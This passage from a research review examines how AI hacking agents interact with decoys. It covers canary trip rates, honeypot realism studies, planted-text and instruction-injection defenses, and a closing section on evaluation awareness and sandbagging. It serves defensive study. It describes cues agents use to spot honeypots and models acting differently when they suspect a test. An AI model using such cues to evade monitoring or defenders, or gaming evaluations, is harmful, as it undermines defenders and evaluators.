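
The entry score can represent this danger if P includes the cost of an alert. After the outside test in the Penn State network, three of every four remaining machines were genuine, so a random entry is worthwhile only if

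0.75 × V > 0.25 × P, which is the same as P < 3V

If the agent loses more than three times the value of a genuine machine when it is caught, it should not enter any of the 16 machines at random. In the company network with 5 decoys among 100 machines, the limit would be 38 times that value.

The risk also grows with every machine the agent enters. If it enters four of the 16 at random, it has a 73 percent chance of hitting at least one honeypot. In the company network, the chance is about 10 percent. The alarm log would record each entry into a honeypot, even if the agent recognized the honeypot at its first command and left.

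## Do agents set off decoys in a working network?

AI agents usually set off a decoy that lies on the way to their target. In an experiment by Ghifiardi, an agent used a planted key in 19 of 20 sessions. In cloud tests by Tracebit, 95.9 percent of the agents that gained administrator rights touched a canary before their first critical action. But when Ghifiardi left a genuine leak open, the agent stole the records without touching any decoys.

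These agents attacked working systems where decoys were mixed in with real assets. Unlike the models that answered the Honeyquest questionnaire, they could take another route or miss a decoy, so the results also depend on where the defender placed the decoys.

### An open leak

In Ghifiardi's first experiment, the mock service's developer page showed a working key to the records. The agent ran on a model with 9.7 billion parameters and had 25 web requests and three minutes to get the records.

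Ghifiardi ran one session without decoys and two with them. The decoys included the backup file with a planted key and a fake internal interface, whose address appeared in two files that list the service's pages for visitors. In the last session, the fake interface also led to an endless series of pages, to keep an intruder busy. The service would have ended the session if the agent had used the planted key or touched decoys twelve times.

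The agent ignored the decoys and stole the records in both sessions that had them. It failed in the session without decoys, where it found the working key but tried wrong addresses for the export until its time ran out. Ghifiardi attributes this to the model's limited ability.

The two successful sessions count as little more than one, because the second was probably a repeat of the first. Both started from the same random seed, each used exactly 8,030 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the agent never reached the part of the decoys that differed between the sessions. Even so, one case is enough to refute the idea that an agent will always explore until it runs into a decoy.

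### A planted key in place of the leak

For the next experiment, Ghifiardi moved the bait to the page where the leak had been. An agent using a 4-billion-parameter model attacked each of three versions of the service 20 times. "Hardened" means Ghifiardi had closed the leak.

| Version | What the developer page returned | Sessions with a theft | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
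| Leak open | A working key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | An error message | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened, with decoy | A planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In each of the 20 rounds, the agent attacked all three versions with the same task and random seed, so Ghifiardi could compare them in pairs. The agent always stole the records from the leaky version and never from the one with the decoy. If the two versions were equally safe, a difference would be as likely to go one way as the other. The probability that all 20 go the same way would then be

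p = 2 × (1/2)^20 ≈ 0.0000019

The two hardened versions had the same result in every pair. Ghifiardi concludes that the prevention came from closing the leak, and that the decoy added a way to identify the attacker and block it, in this case for 15 minutes.

The experiment supports this conclusion, but its design left no theft for the decoy to prevent. The service had only one planted weakness, so once Ghifiardi had closed it, there was no working key for the agent to find. A decoy could prevent a theft if a second weakness were still open and the service shut the agent out before it found that weakness. Ghifiardi's cloud test gives some support for this, because the attacker lost its access after a honeypot login, while all 100 requests from a legitimate client still went through. But the attacker was a program that followed a fixed order, so the test gives no evidence about what an agent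 would find first.

The result of 19 out of 20 also doesn't measure how well the decoy deceived the model. The agent's instructions specified which pages to look at and where to export the records, and the planted key was the only one it could find. Ghifiardi also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and limited each turn to 256 tokens, which left little room to consider whether the key was a trap.

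In the remaining session, the agent read the page with the planted key, sent a key that the service did not recognize, and spent its other turns on a page that did not exist. The agent more likely miscopied the key than avoided the trap, but the alarm log would look the same in either case.

### Teams of small agents

Ghifiardi also ran attacks by teams of agents, in which some agents searched for keys and others tried to use them. Each team attacked the service with the planted key once. Each agent had its own identity, so the service could shut out one without affecting the rest.

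In one attack, four of the five hostile agents used the planted key. In another, three of five did, and the service shut them out 39, 54 and 59 seconds after showing them the key. These three sent 58 more requests, and some tried the planted key again minutes later. Losing access evidently did not make them conclude that the key was fake.

In a third attack, no agent used the key, but the six agents were sharing one computer and managed about five turns each before their three minutes ran out. No team stole any records, but this is weak evidence that the defense worked, because in the attack with three captures, the agents sent all 90 of their export requests to an address that did not exist.

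Ghifiardi tested only two small, locally run models on one mock service, and warns that the results may not apply to larger models or real applications.

### Tracebit's canaries in cloud accounts

Tracebit tested far stronger models. The company sells canaries and calls AI agents that carry out attacks "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit", so it had a strong interest in finding that canaries still catch them.

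Tracebit ran its June 2026 benchmark in a live environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. It scored 599 of its 951 runs, which covered ten models and four conditions. hrbrmstr describes the benchmark as a replication of the Tularosa study, so the four conditions probably varied whether decoys were present and whether the agents received a warning. Tracebit later named Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 as the five most capable models from this research.

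The agents first made contact with a canary after a median of less than two minutes. They took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights, and Brucato puts the median warning time before the first critical action at eight minutes.

Brucato's 95.9 percent figure covers only the runs in which an agent gained administrator rights, although it is first given as a share of "those runs" right after a mention of all 951. The agents that gained those rights had probably searched the account more thoroughly than the ones that failed, and so had more chances to encounter a canary. These runs matter most to a defender, but an evaluator who wants to know how often agents in general touch a canary needs the other runs too.

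Agents can set off a decoy even when there is only one in the network. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes a follow-up test of the five most capable models in an account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. In some runs, one resource was a planted secret (a stored password or key) containing text meant to trigger the model's own safety rules and make it stop. Every agent that completed an attack path in these runs also set off the decoy at some point. However, agents completed a path in only 15 percent of these runs, so the result is based on about eleven runs if Tracebit divided its 152 runs evenly between setups with and without the decoy.

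The agents' instructions help explain why they found the decoy so reliably. Tracebit told them to explore the environment fully, have as much impact as possible without destroying anything, and act stealthily where possible. An agent that reads every secret in an account will also read the planted one, even if it is trying to be stealthy.

In November 2026, Tracebit tested agents in a version of ARTEX, a framework that gives a team of AI agents a goal and lets them work out how to reach it. As Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* recounts, Google's incident responders have seen real attackers use ARTEX to explore cloud environments. The agents touched a canary in all 59 runs:

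| Model | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached an objective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 |

These runs also contained nine traps, including the fake security report, meant to waste the agents' time or steer them away from real targets. The traps may have changed where the agents went, so the result does not isolate the effect of ordinary canaries. Without canaries or traps, agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs.

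ARTEX itself encourages agents to touch many assets. It counts the assets it has tested, and in one example its planning component flagged for review the 101 out of 349 that were still untested. Tracebit cites Google as saying that such frameworks give up stealth to gain speed. GPT-6 Astra took three to eight times as long as the other models to reach its first canary, but it may have been slower rather than more careful.

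### Did the agents suspect anything?

Tracebit's posts on the June benchmark report what agents touched and how far they got, but not how often an agent wrote that it suspected a canary, so the trip rates don't distinguish agents that missed the deception from agents that noticed it and went ahead.

Tracebit's later research includes individual cases of agents recognizing decoys. In one run described in *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, GLM 5.3 recognized that a decoy service was effectively endless. The account mentions 825 pages made from the same six fragments. An agent can notice this kind of repetition only by requesting page after page, and by then it has already set off any alarm on the service. Tracebit also writes, in its account of building its test range, that agents "spotted our fake AWS", but there they had recognized the whole environment as fake rather than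 one decoy in it.

Tracebit found more capable models harder to deceive. It reports that when all nine traps were present in the October tests, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached no objective in 40 runs. Opus reached one in 3 of 10 runs, GLM in 2 of 10 and Astra in 8 of 10. However, these figures measure only whether agents reached an objective with the traps present, and an agent can do that even if it touches every decoy in the account.

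The strongest evidence that thinking about deception affects agents comes from the benchmark runs that included a warning. When Tracebit told agents that deception might be present, full compromise fell from 20 percent of runs to 3 percent. hrbrmstr singles out a large drop for Claude Opus 4.7. But the warned agents still set off canaries, according to *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* (Art, 2026). They may also have mistaken real targets for traps and passed them up, as agents did after reading Tracebit's fake report.

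Cox (2026) points out in *Context bombs* that defenders can't normally give such a warning, because attackers write their agents' instructions. The fake report put the warning where the agent would read it anyway.

### Why placement matters as much as disguise

A good disguise can only affect an agent that meets the decoy. Suppose agents meet a certain decoy in 10 percent of runs and use it in 90 percent of those. These numbers are invented, and the alarm always works:

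P(alert) = 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

A disguise that fooled every agent would raise the chance of an alert to only 10 percent. Moving the decoy to a place that agents visit in 90 percent of runs, without improving its disguise, would raise the chance to 81 percent.

Placement also affects whether an agent pursues a decoy it has found. Ghifiardi concludes from the contrast between the two experiments that bait works when it is where the attacker has to look. On a real network, the defender doesn't know every weakness, so an attacker may still find a route that no decoy covers.

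How convincing a decoy must be depends on when it raises an alert. Ghifiardi's planted key raised one only when an agent used it, whereas Tracebit's canaries raise one as soon as someone reads the secret. An agent that noticed a clumsy fake password inside a Tracebit canary would already have triggered the alert.

Some clues are visible before the agent reads the secret. Tracebit warns that AI can quickly pick out old canaries that do not match their environment, or that nobody has accessed for six months. It now tries to make the names and contents of its decoys fit their surroundings, and places them where an attacker would expect them. A database password, for example, looks more natural among other database passwords than on a salesperson's desktop.

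### Three reasons for an untouched decoy

An agent may leave a decoy untouched because the agent never encountered it. In Ghifiardi's third team attack, the agents had so few turns that they left most of the service unexplored. An agent that crashes, refuses the task or gets stuck at the first step would also fail to reach the decoy. Such runs lower the trip rate, but they give no evidence about whether agents can recognize decoys.

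The agent may also have seen the decoy but not needed it. Ghifiardi gives this explanation for the sessions with the open leak, where the agent already had a working key. The result alone can't rule out that the agent never saw the decoys. The agent would have seen the fake interface's address only by opening one of the two files that listed it. The agent's record of requests would settle the question, since it shows which pages the agent saw.

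The remaining reason is that the agent recognized the decoy, but none of Ghifiardi's sessions contains a clear example. Even the legitimate agent that saw the planted key and left it alone never managed to export any records with its own key, so it may simply have failed at its task.

In the next test, a more capable agent will probably meet more decoys because it explores further, but it may have less need to try them because it finds real weaknesses faster. It could therefore set off decoys more or less often without any change in how well it recognizes them.

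### Legitimate agents that take the bait

The assumption that legitimate users never touch a decoy is weaker for AI agents, which may follow leads that an employee would ignore. In one of Ghifiardi's team attacks, the legitimate agent lost its access after using a planted key. It ran on the same small model as the attackers, and the service could not tell its mistake from their attacks. Ghifiardi therefore advises defenders to treat the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, and to respond with measures that are easy to undo, such as the 15-minute block.

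A similar problem exists outside the lab. According to Tracebit, coding agents on engineers' laptops have real cloud credentials and "read everything they can reach, including canaries". Its customers ask whether an alert came from a developer's agent or an attacker's. Tracebit now sells a feature that labels alerts from approved agents and teaches those agents to avoid canaries, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem. It gives no figures for how often the problem occurs.

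Even rare mistakes could produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose a company's agents do 1,000 jobs a day and touch a canary in one job out of 1,000, while a real intruder appears once a month. The company would receive about 30 false alerts for every real one.

Careful placement can reduce such mistakes. Tracebit argues that an attacking agent is more likely to list and read all the secrets in an account, while an agent fixing a fault usually reads the one it needs. A decoy among the secrets would then catch the attacker without flagging the legitimate agent. Ghifiardi's planted key, however, was on a page that might well interest both. The more likely an attacker is to come across a decoy, the more the defender has to check that no legitimate agent will come across it too.

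### What honeypots on the internet can show

Honeypots on the public internet attract real attackers, who do not know that anyone is studying them. These honeypots can record which planted keys a visitor takes, how soon someone tries to use the keys, and for what purpose.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six machines in Google's cloud that stole 53 planted AWS keys from a small fleet of honeypots over six days, starting in late August 2026. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thief tried to use the keys to run the cheapest AI model on Amazon's Bedrock service. Each visit began with a request that hrbrmstr calls a canary detector, but the visitor took the planted keys anyway.

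The visitor falsely identified itself as the web crawlers of several AI companies, including ClaudeBot and GrokBot, but hrbrmstr attributes the whole campaign to an operator running a single script. The case shows how fast automated attackers use a stolen key, but it is not evidence of how AI agents behave.

Researchers therefore need other ways to tell whether a visitor is a person, a script or an AI agent. hrbrmstr has watched frustrated people try, "complete with typos", to work out why their commands failed on an imitation router. Ghifiardi cites a honeypot that Reworr and Volkov built to detect AI agents, which contains hidden instructions for language models and measures response times. A visitor that follows an instruction in a server's reply is probably a language model, since an ordinary script would ignore it. But an agent that notices the instruction and refuses would be harder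 to identify.

A more basic problem is that agents that recognize the honeypot are hard to count. If an agent becomes suspicious at the first reply and leaves, the log contains only one short connection, much like those from the many programs that scan the internet. The operator then learns mostly about the agents that stayed. If 40 agents try a planted password, they might be all the agents that came, or they might be a tenth of 400, with the other 360 having recognized the trap and left.

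In a test network, the evaluators know how many agents they started and can read what each one did. The operator of a public honeypot does not know how many attackers avoided it, because some never connect. An attacker who uses a search engine to filter out likely honeypots, as Baines did with the apparent Confluence servers, leaves no trace in them.

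## Are more realistic decoys harder for agents to recognize?

Realistic decoys are harder to recognize, at least for an agent that knows to look for them. In one experiment, an AI agent recognized two crude web honeypots in 97 and 99 percent of runs, but the most realistic one in only 38 percent. Other researchers have used realistic decoys to protect websites, and in one study successful attacks fell from 29 of 60 to none. But most of these researchers measured how much time agents spent on the decoys, and an agent can spend a long time on a decoy before recognizing it.

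### The parts of realism

A fully realistic decoy has four properties:

- Each reply looks right, with the content and format a genuine system would produce.
- Replies agree over time. A machine that gives its network address as one number does not later give another.
- Contents fit the organization, so a shop's decoy contains products and orders, not school timetables.
- Actions have effects. If a visitor creates a file, it is still there ten commands later.

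A decoy can have some of these properties without the others. A honeypot with canned replies rarely contradicts itself, but it can't answer an unusual request. One that uses a language model can reply plausibly to almost anything, as long as each reply is consistent with everything it has already made up. Bridges and colleagues explain that defenders like these honeypots because they promise convincing deception without the danger of giving an intruder a real machine.

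### Do the replies agree?

*ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a decoy's replies look right and agree over time. The researchers gave Cowrie and 23 configurations of language models 1,032 sequences of three commands that an intruder might use to explore a Linux machine's network, then its software, then its hardware. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each reply matched the output the researchers had recorded for that command on a physical computer, and whether the three replies in a sequence contradicted one another.

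| System | Authentic replies: network | Software | Hardware | Sequences without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 21% | 15% | 15% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 33% | 19% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 35% | 33% | 22% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33% | 35% | 22% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 15% | 5% | 9% |

The best models wrote more authentic replies than Cowrie but contradicted themselves far more often. No model configuration completed more than 21 percent of the sequences without a contradiction. Cowrie may be more consistent because it supports few commands and so has few chances to produce conflicting details.

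Wang and colleagues conclude that authenticity declines as an interaction gets deeper. But the third command always concerns hardware, so the change of subject may explain the decline instead. In one of the eight categories, the state of network connections, Sonnet's authenticity rose from 26 to 35 percent. Every system also received the same commands regardless of its earlier replies, so a later command could name a device that the honeypot had never mentioned. The test itself may therefore have caused some of the contradictions.

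All the models received the same prompt, and none had a separate record of the simulated machine's state. Such a record might prevent many contradictions. The experiment also had no attacker, so it shows that contradictions are common but not whether an agent would notice them.

### Honeyval: agents that could say "honeypot"

In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents recognized honeypots. They had language models imitate 16 small web applications, such as a wiki, a shopping cart and a login service. The model received a technical description of the application and wrote the reply to every request. For comparison, the researchers built honeypots that followed simple fixed rules.

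The attacking agents received the same description and a goal, such as deleting a table from the database. They were told that they might be facing a honeypot and that they could report it and leave. In one control task, the agents attacked genuine versions of the applications, to measure how often they mistook a real application for a honeypot. In the other, the honeypots went through each application's ordinary function tests, to measure how faithfully they imitated it.

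Vero and colleagues tested five models as honeypots against four attacking agents, which recognized the honeypots in 24 percent of runs on average. The agents recognized rule-based honeypots at what the researchers call "an overwhelming rate". The model-driven honeypots also received more requests per attack, averaging 78.5 compared with 30.7 for the rule-based ones.

Vero and colleagues then tested ten honeypot designs against a single agent, Google's Gemini CLI. Seven of them show the pattern:

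| Honeypot | Function tests passed | Delay per reply | Recognized | Requests per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 2.5 s | 38% | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reusing stored replies | 81% | 2.5 s | 59% | 77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, often without the earlier requests | 61% | 8.8 s | 66% | 110 |
| DiffusionGemma | 89% | 0.6 s | 50% | 82 |
| DiffusionGemma, often without the earlier requests | 28% | 0.9 s | 82% | 130 |
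| Trapster with a language model | 11% | 0.5 s | 99% | 44 |
| Trapster with fixed patterns | 6% | under 0.01 s | 97% | 47 |

Trapster is an existing honeypot program not designed to imitate a particular application in detail. Across all ten designs, the agent recognized honeypots less often when they passed more function tests (rank correlation −0.89). Vero and colleagues saw no clear relationship among the five models in their main experiment, but the honeypots in that experiment differed much less, passing 71 to 98 percent of the tests.

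Recognition rose from 38 to 59 percent when the honeypot used stored replies from earlier experiments. This is the cleanest comparison because the delay stayed the same, but the replies could conflict with what the agent had just done. The result fits the reasons the agents gave. They mostly cited replies that conflicted with the application's description or with earlier requests. They also mentioned slow replies, but the faster honeypots in the table were not harder to recognize, probably because they were less faithful.

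Gemini CLI called about a quarter of the genuine applications honeypots, so its 38 percent detection rate against the most faithful design is only slightly better than it would get by suspecting real and fake applications equally. Its detection rates of 97 and 99 percent against Trapster reflect real recognition.

The experiment also shows that attack length is a poor measure of recognition. When the researchers told the honeypots to convince the attacker that the application was secure, the average attack grew from 78.5 to 101.9 requests, even though recognition rose from 24 to 45 percent. Honeypots that tried to slip instructions to the attacking model did worse, with shorter attacks and 50 percent recognition. Pasquini and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions.

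### Planted text: an early success that faded

The first defenses against AI attackers were much simpler. In 2025, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted false information where an agent would read it, such as in logs, file names and hidden comments on web pages. They tested this on 11 practice machines against PentestGPT running on GPT-4o. Without the planted text, the agent found a way into the machine in 19 of 33 runs. With ten planted texts on each machine, it failed in all 33 runs.

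The researchers did not warn the agent in these runs or ask whether it recognized anything. In a separate test of individual texts, they counted a text as successful if its false information reached the agent's notes or the agent behaved as intended. By this standard, the texts succeeded 55 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the model.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o resistant:

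| Version of the agent | Planted texts it rejected | Genuine texts it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Given similar examples of planted text | 11% | 8% |
| Told about the defenses in its instructions | 99% | 94% |
| Trained on 2,000 examples | 82% | 49% |
| Majority vote of all the methods | 82% | 25% |

The instructions made the agent avoid planted texts by avoiding almost everything. The vote was the best compromise, but an agent that still falls for 14 percent of planted texts has a 78 percent chance of falling for at least one in ten:

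1 − (1 − 0.142)^10 ≈ 0.78

Newer agents handle suspicion better. In Honeyval, warning agents about honeypots had no consistent effect on how often they broke into genuine vulnerable applications. With the warning, their success rates went from 60 to 59 percent, from 55 to 69, from 93 to 99 and from 91 to 89.

The planted texts also seem to have become much less effective. When *AgentSnare*, described below, planted 13 items based on this and similar work, agents using 2026 models exploited as many sites as before. In *WebMaze*, scanners still reached at least 92 percent of the vulnerable pages on one practice site defended with the 2025 tool. These studies used other targets and measures, so they do not prove that better models caused the difference.

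### Decoys that grow during the attack

In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a decoy whose contents stay consistent and where an intruder's actions have lasting effects. The protected website mentions a maintenance login in several places where intruders usually look. The login leads to a simulated machine. When the agent looks somewhere new on it, a small language model generates what the agent finds, such as a settings file with a database password. Ordinary software checks this new content against a record of everything the decoy has already shown, stores it and uses it to answer later commands. Files that the agent deletes also stay deleted.

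The researchers ran PentestGPT with four models against 15 websites with known security holes, three times each. A site counted as exploited if any of the three attempts succeeded.

| Defense | Sites exploited |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 60 |
| 13 planted items | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd, a honeypot run by a language model | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 0 of 60 |

The last three defenses used the same entrance, so the differences in their results come from what the agents found inside. In a smaller comparison, one attacking model exploited 1 of 15 sites when a decoy written by GPT-6 Luna had a lasting record, and 4 of 15 when it did not. These numbers are small, but they suggest that lasting effects and consistent replies help protect the sites.

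Wang and colleagues measured engagement but report no recognition rate. AgentSnare took up 49.9 percent of the agents' tool calls, and 648 of their 724 claims of success rested on evidence from the decoy. These claims suggest that the agents often believed the evidence. An agent that thinks it has already succeeded has less reason to keep attacking the real site, which may help explain how a decoy that absorbed half the effort prevented every real success. The researchers also trained the decoy's model for engagement, by selecting from several possible inventions the one that best kept a simulated attacker exploring. They considered the attacker's suspicion only to break ties.

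According to the paper, the 13 planted items failed because advanced agents recognize and bypass them. The agents' records show that recognition explains at most part of the failure. Agents ignored six items that did not fit what they were investigating, abandoned five after one or two checks, and set two aside because evidence from the real site was stronger.

In the main experiment, the researchers did not warn agents about decoys. In another test, they used GPT-5.4 with Rouxii, the agent that Cordeiro and colleagues had built to look for honeypots. Rouxii exploited only 3 of 15 sites without AgentSnare and none with it, so the decoy had few successful attacks to prevent. Rouxii spent about as much effort on the decoy as the unwarned agent had, but the share of its success claims based on decoy evidence fell from 97 to 78 percent, apparently because it was more careful about what it reported.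 A list of known fingerprints is also little help against a decoy whose fingerprint no one has published.

Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, found a much smaller effect. They placed a fake endpoint, an address that accepts requests, beside a real, vulnerable one. A language model adapted the fake endpoint's replies to the agent's behavior and eventually tried to get the agent to reveal the key it used to access its own underlying model. Eight attack agents, each run with two models, made three attempts against each defense.

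Attacks on the real endpoint succeeded in 46 of 48 runs without a defense (95.8 percent), 44 with a fixed fake reply, and 38 with AgentTrap (79.2 percent), which adapts its replies. The six-run difference between fixed and adapted replies could be chance. Two of the eight agents, CAI and PentestAgent, account for six of the eight successes lost with AgentTrap, and they were the only agents that ever handed over their keys.

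Wang and colleagues read the agents' records but did not measure recognition systematically. Three agents running on Claude models recognized the request for a key as an attempt to steal it and refused. Two of those three still broke into the real endpoint in every run, as they had without a defense. CAI's instructions included checking replies for malicious content, but it handed over its key in five of six runs.

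### Decoys planned from the real application

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, used a language model to fit decoys to the organization. The model read the application's source code, predicted where an intruder would attack, and planned fake pages and honeytokens that matched the site. During an attack, a fixed program monitored each visitor. If a visitor touched a decoy or attacked one of the predicted weak spots, the program sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which the researchers call the shadow.

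The shadow is about as realistic as a decoy can be, since it is the same software with a fake secret in it. The following results are for the version that ran without a language model during the attack:

| Attacker and tasks | Real site compromised without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

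Only 31 of the 40 ARTEX runs with decoys on the original tasks were valid, but none of the recorded invalid runs compromised the real site either. ARTEX's attacks still worked on the shadow in 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, so the defense diverted many working attacks to where they did no harm.

All the agents had instructions to be skeptical of conveniently placed shortcuts. Skepticism did not protect them from being moved, because the program reacted to their actions, whatever they believed. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs with decoys, yet the defense stopped most of its attacks. In 17 of the 31 valid ARTEX runs on the original tasks, the agent revealed itself by attacking a predicted weak spot before touching any decoy. Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with one that only blocks such visitors, so the results do not show how much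 the decoys added.

ARTEX's final reports give some evidence that it recognized decoys. Across 110 valid runs against two versions of the defense, ARTEX presented a planted secret as genuine in 30 reports and recorded one but questioned it in 7. Its doubts came from checking for consistency. In one run, it noticed that a page returned the same secret for every request, even one about a connection that should have failed. ARTEX called some item a decoy or trap in ten reports, but in five of these it still presented another planted secret as real.

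*WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) makes decoys by copying the layout and style of a site's own pages. It fills the copies with invented content and connects them into a large fake section. Hidden links in the genuine pages lead to this section. The links resemble components that the site already uses, so a scanner that avoids all such components will also miss genuine parts of the site.

In 216 runs on 12 applications, WebMaze decoys made up an average of 93.0 percent of the different pages that three AI-driven scanners requested. When the researchers told the scanners about the fake section and instructed them to avoid it, the averages still ranged from 85.6 to 94.8 percent. On one practice site, scanners reached every vulnerable page without WebMaze and none with it.

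Zeng and colleagues infer that the scanners could not reliably distinguish decoy pages from genuine ones. But they did not ask the scanners to label pages, and other explanations are possible. WebMaze added up to 405 decoy pages to applications with 1 to 200 genuine ones, so a scanner that explored without preference would also request many decoys. Two of the scanners guess addresses from a prepared list, so they can reach decoys without following a link. One of these, AWE, stayed within half a percentage point of 94.3 percent whatever its instructions were, so its language model may have had little control over which pages it visited.

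Better disguise also contributed little. The researchers removed either the simple hidden links, which were separate elements, or the more elaborate traps built into the site's existing code. For the scanner that navigates with a browser, the decoy share fell from 89.1 to 9.0 percent without the simple links, but only to 87.5 percent without the elaborate traps. Neither change made much difference for the other two scanners.

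The table compares the conditions under which these five defenses were successful:

| Defense | Did agents have a warning? | Did researchers measure recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text (Ayzenshteyn and colleagues) | Not in the attacks on machines | Only in a separate test of single texts |
| AgentSnare | Only in one smaller test | No, only engagement |
| AgentTrap | No, except for one agent's standard instructions | No, but the researchers describe cases |
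| Gingerbread House | Yes, a general call for skepticism | Only in ARTEX's final reports |
| WebMaze | In two of three conditions | No, only the pages requested |

### When crude bait is enough

In the Honeyquest questionnaire, language models took the same conspicuous bait about twice as often as people did. The questionnaire did not compare crude bait with realistic bait, so this result does not show whether more realistic bait would fool models more often.

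Both findings can hold because realism affects only recognition. Let r be the share of decoys an agent recognizes before touching them, and a the share of recognized decoys it leaves alone. If the agent uses every decoy that it takes for genuine, then

P(touches a decoy it meets) = 1 − r × a

This illustration uses Gemini CLI's recognition rates of 99 percent for a crude honeypot and 38 percent for a faithful one. *Hacking the Hackers* reports that models that had named a trap in the questionnaire avoided it only 20 percent of the time. The other column assumes an agent that avoids 90 percent of the traps it recognizes.

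| Decoy | Agent avoids 20% of recognized decoys | Agent avoids 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Crude (r = 0.99) | 80% touched | 11% touched |
| Faithful (r = 0.38) | 92% touched | 66% touched |

Realism raises the rate by 55 percentage points for an agent that acts on its suspicions, but by 12 points for one that seldom does, and the smaller increase may not be worth the effort. Cordeiro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about instructed attackers, and call more robust decoys the natural next step for defenders.

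The calculation also assumes that the agent can see the relevant clues before it touches the decoy. Most of the realism in Honeyval and AgentSnare appears only after a visitor enters the decoy, so it keeps the visitor busy but hardly affects whether the visitor touches the decoy.

### What realism costs

Language models have made realistic decoy content cheaper to produce. Roh and colleagues' system typically planned the decoys for one application in 7 to 16 minutes, for $2.00 to $2.40. In Honeyval, the attackers' model fees were on average 3.5 times those of the honeypots. Fast replies are harder to achieve. The five models in Honeyval's main experiment took 3.3 to 13.7 seconds for a typical reply, whereas AgentSnare's small model and stored record answered in about 0.16 seconds on a single graphics card. Wang and colleagues estimate that commercial models would cost the defender $0.31 to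 $3.61 for each agent that AgentSnare traps.

The danger to the owner depends on how the decoy achieves its realism. Unlike a honeypot that only writes plausible replies, the Gingerbread House shadow is a real system. ARTEX often took it over, so the defense depends on keeping the shadow isolated. Although the shadow is a real copy, in seven runs an agent that could run commands on a machine was able to see internal names that distinguished it from the real site.

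Legitimate users may also enter a convincing decoy by mistake. Roh and colleagues used a simple program to imitate ordinary browsing on the site after each of 117 recorded attacks with decoys. The defense never moved the program to the shadow, although it twice treated it as suspicious because of broken links. But the program did not log in, search or upload anything. If the defense moved a real user by mistake, that user would stay on the fake site. In Zeng and colleagues' check, one author browsed the 12 applications and noticed no difference. The AgentTrap researchers have not yet measured the effect on users.

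None of these checks involved a legitimate AI agent. These agents read hidden links and page comments that a person never sees. More convincing planted keys would probably lead to more mistakes like the one in Ghifiardi's experiment.

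## Is recognizing a decoy the same as recognizing a test?

An agent may believe that a password is a trap in a real company's network, or it may believe that the whole network is a test. These beliefs can lead to opposite actions, because a trap in a real network is a reason to stay away, whereas a planted password in a test may look like a clue the designers want the agent to find. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, asked Claude Mythos 5 whether the owner of a small software project was a real person. The model called the project "a designed lure" and concluded that attacking it was part of the exercise. The owner was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

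### Four combinations

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, stated or inferred, that it is in a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this belief can distort results. A model may underperform on a test of its abilities (sandbagging), or it may act safer and more cooperative than it is.

In the imagined run from the beginning, the agent found a login for a backup machine in an administrator's notes. What it does with the login depends on both beliefs:

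| | Thinks the network is real | Thinks the network is a test |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the login is genuine | Uses it, like an intruder who suspects nothing | Uses it, perhaps less carefully because no one can come to harm |
| Thinks the login is a decoy | Looks for another route, or takes the risk if the reward is high enough | Avoids it to get a good score, or uses it because an alert has no consequences |

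Evaluators who plant decoys usually want to know what an agent does when it suspects a trap in a real network, where a defender could cut off its access. An agent that thinks it is in a test may see no such danger. The agent may even use a login because it is sure someone planted the login, since designers of hacking exercises leave clues on purpose. If it thinks the evaluators are judging its conduct, it may refuse to attack anything, whether or not it suspects the login is a decoy.

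What an agent thinks a test is for may matter more than whether it notices the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six models responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they notice one. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Describing what the test measured shifted the results substantially, and correct and false descriptions shifted them in opposite directions.

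Warnings about decoys may work in a similar way. Tracebit's warning sharply reduced full compromise. It may have made the agents wary of traps, but it may also have suggested to them what Tracebit was testing.

### Honeypots in alignment testing

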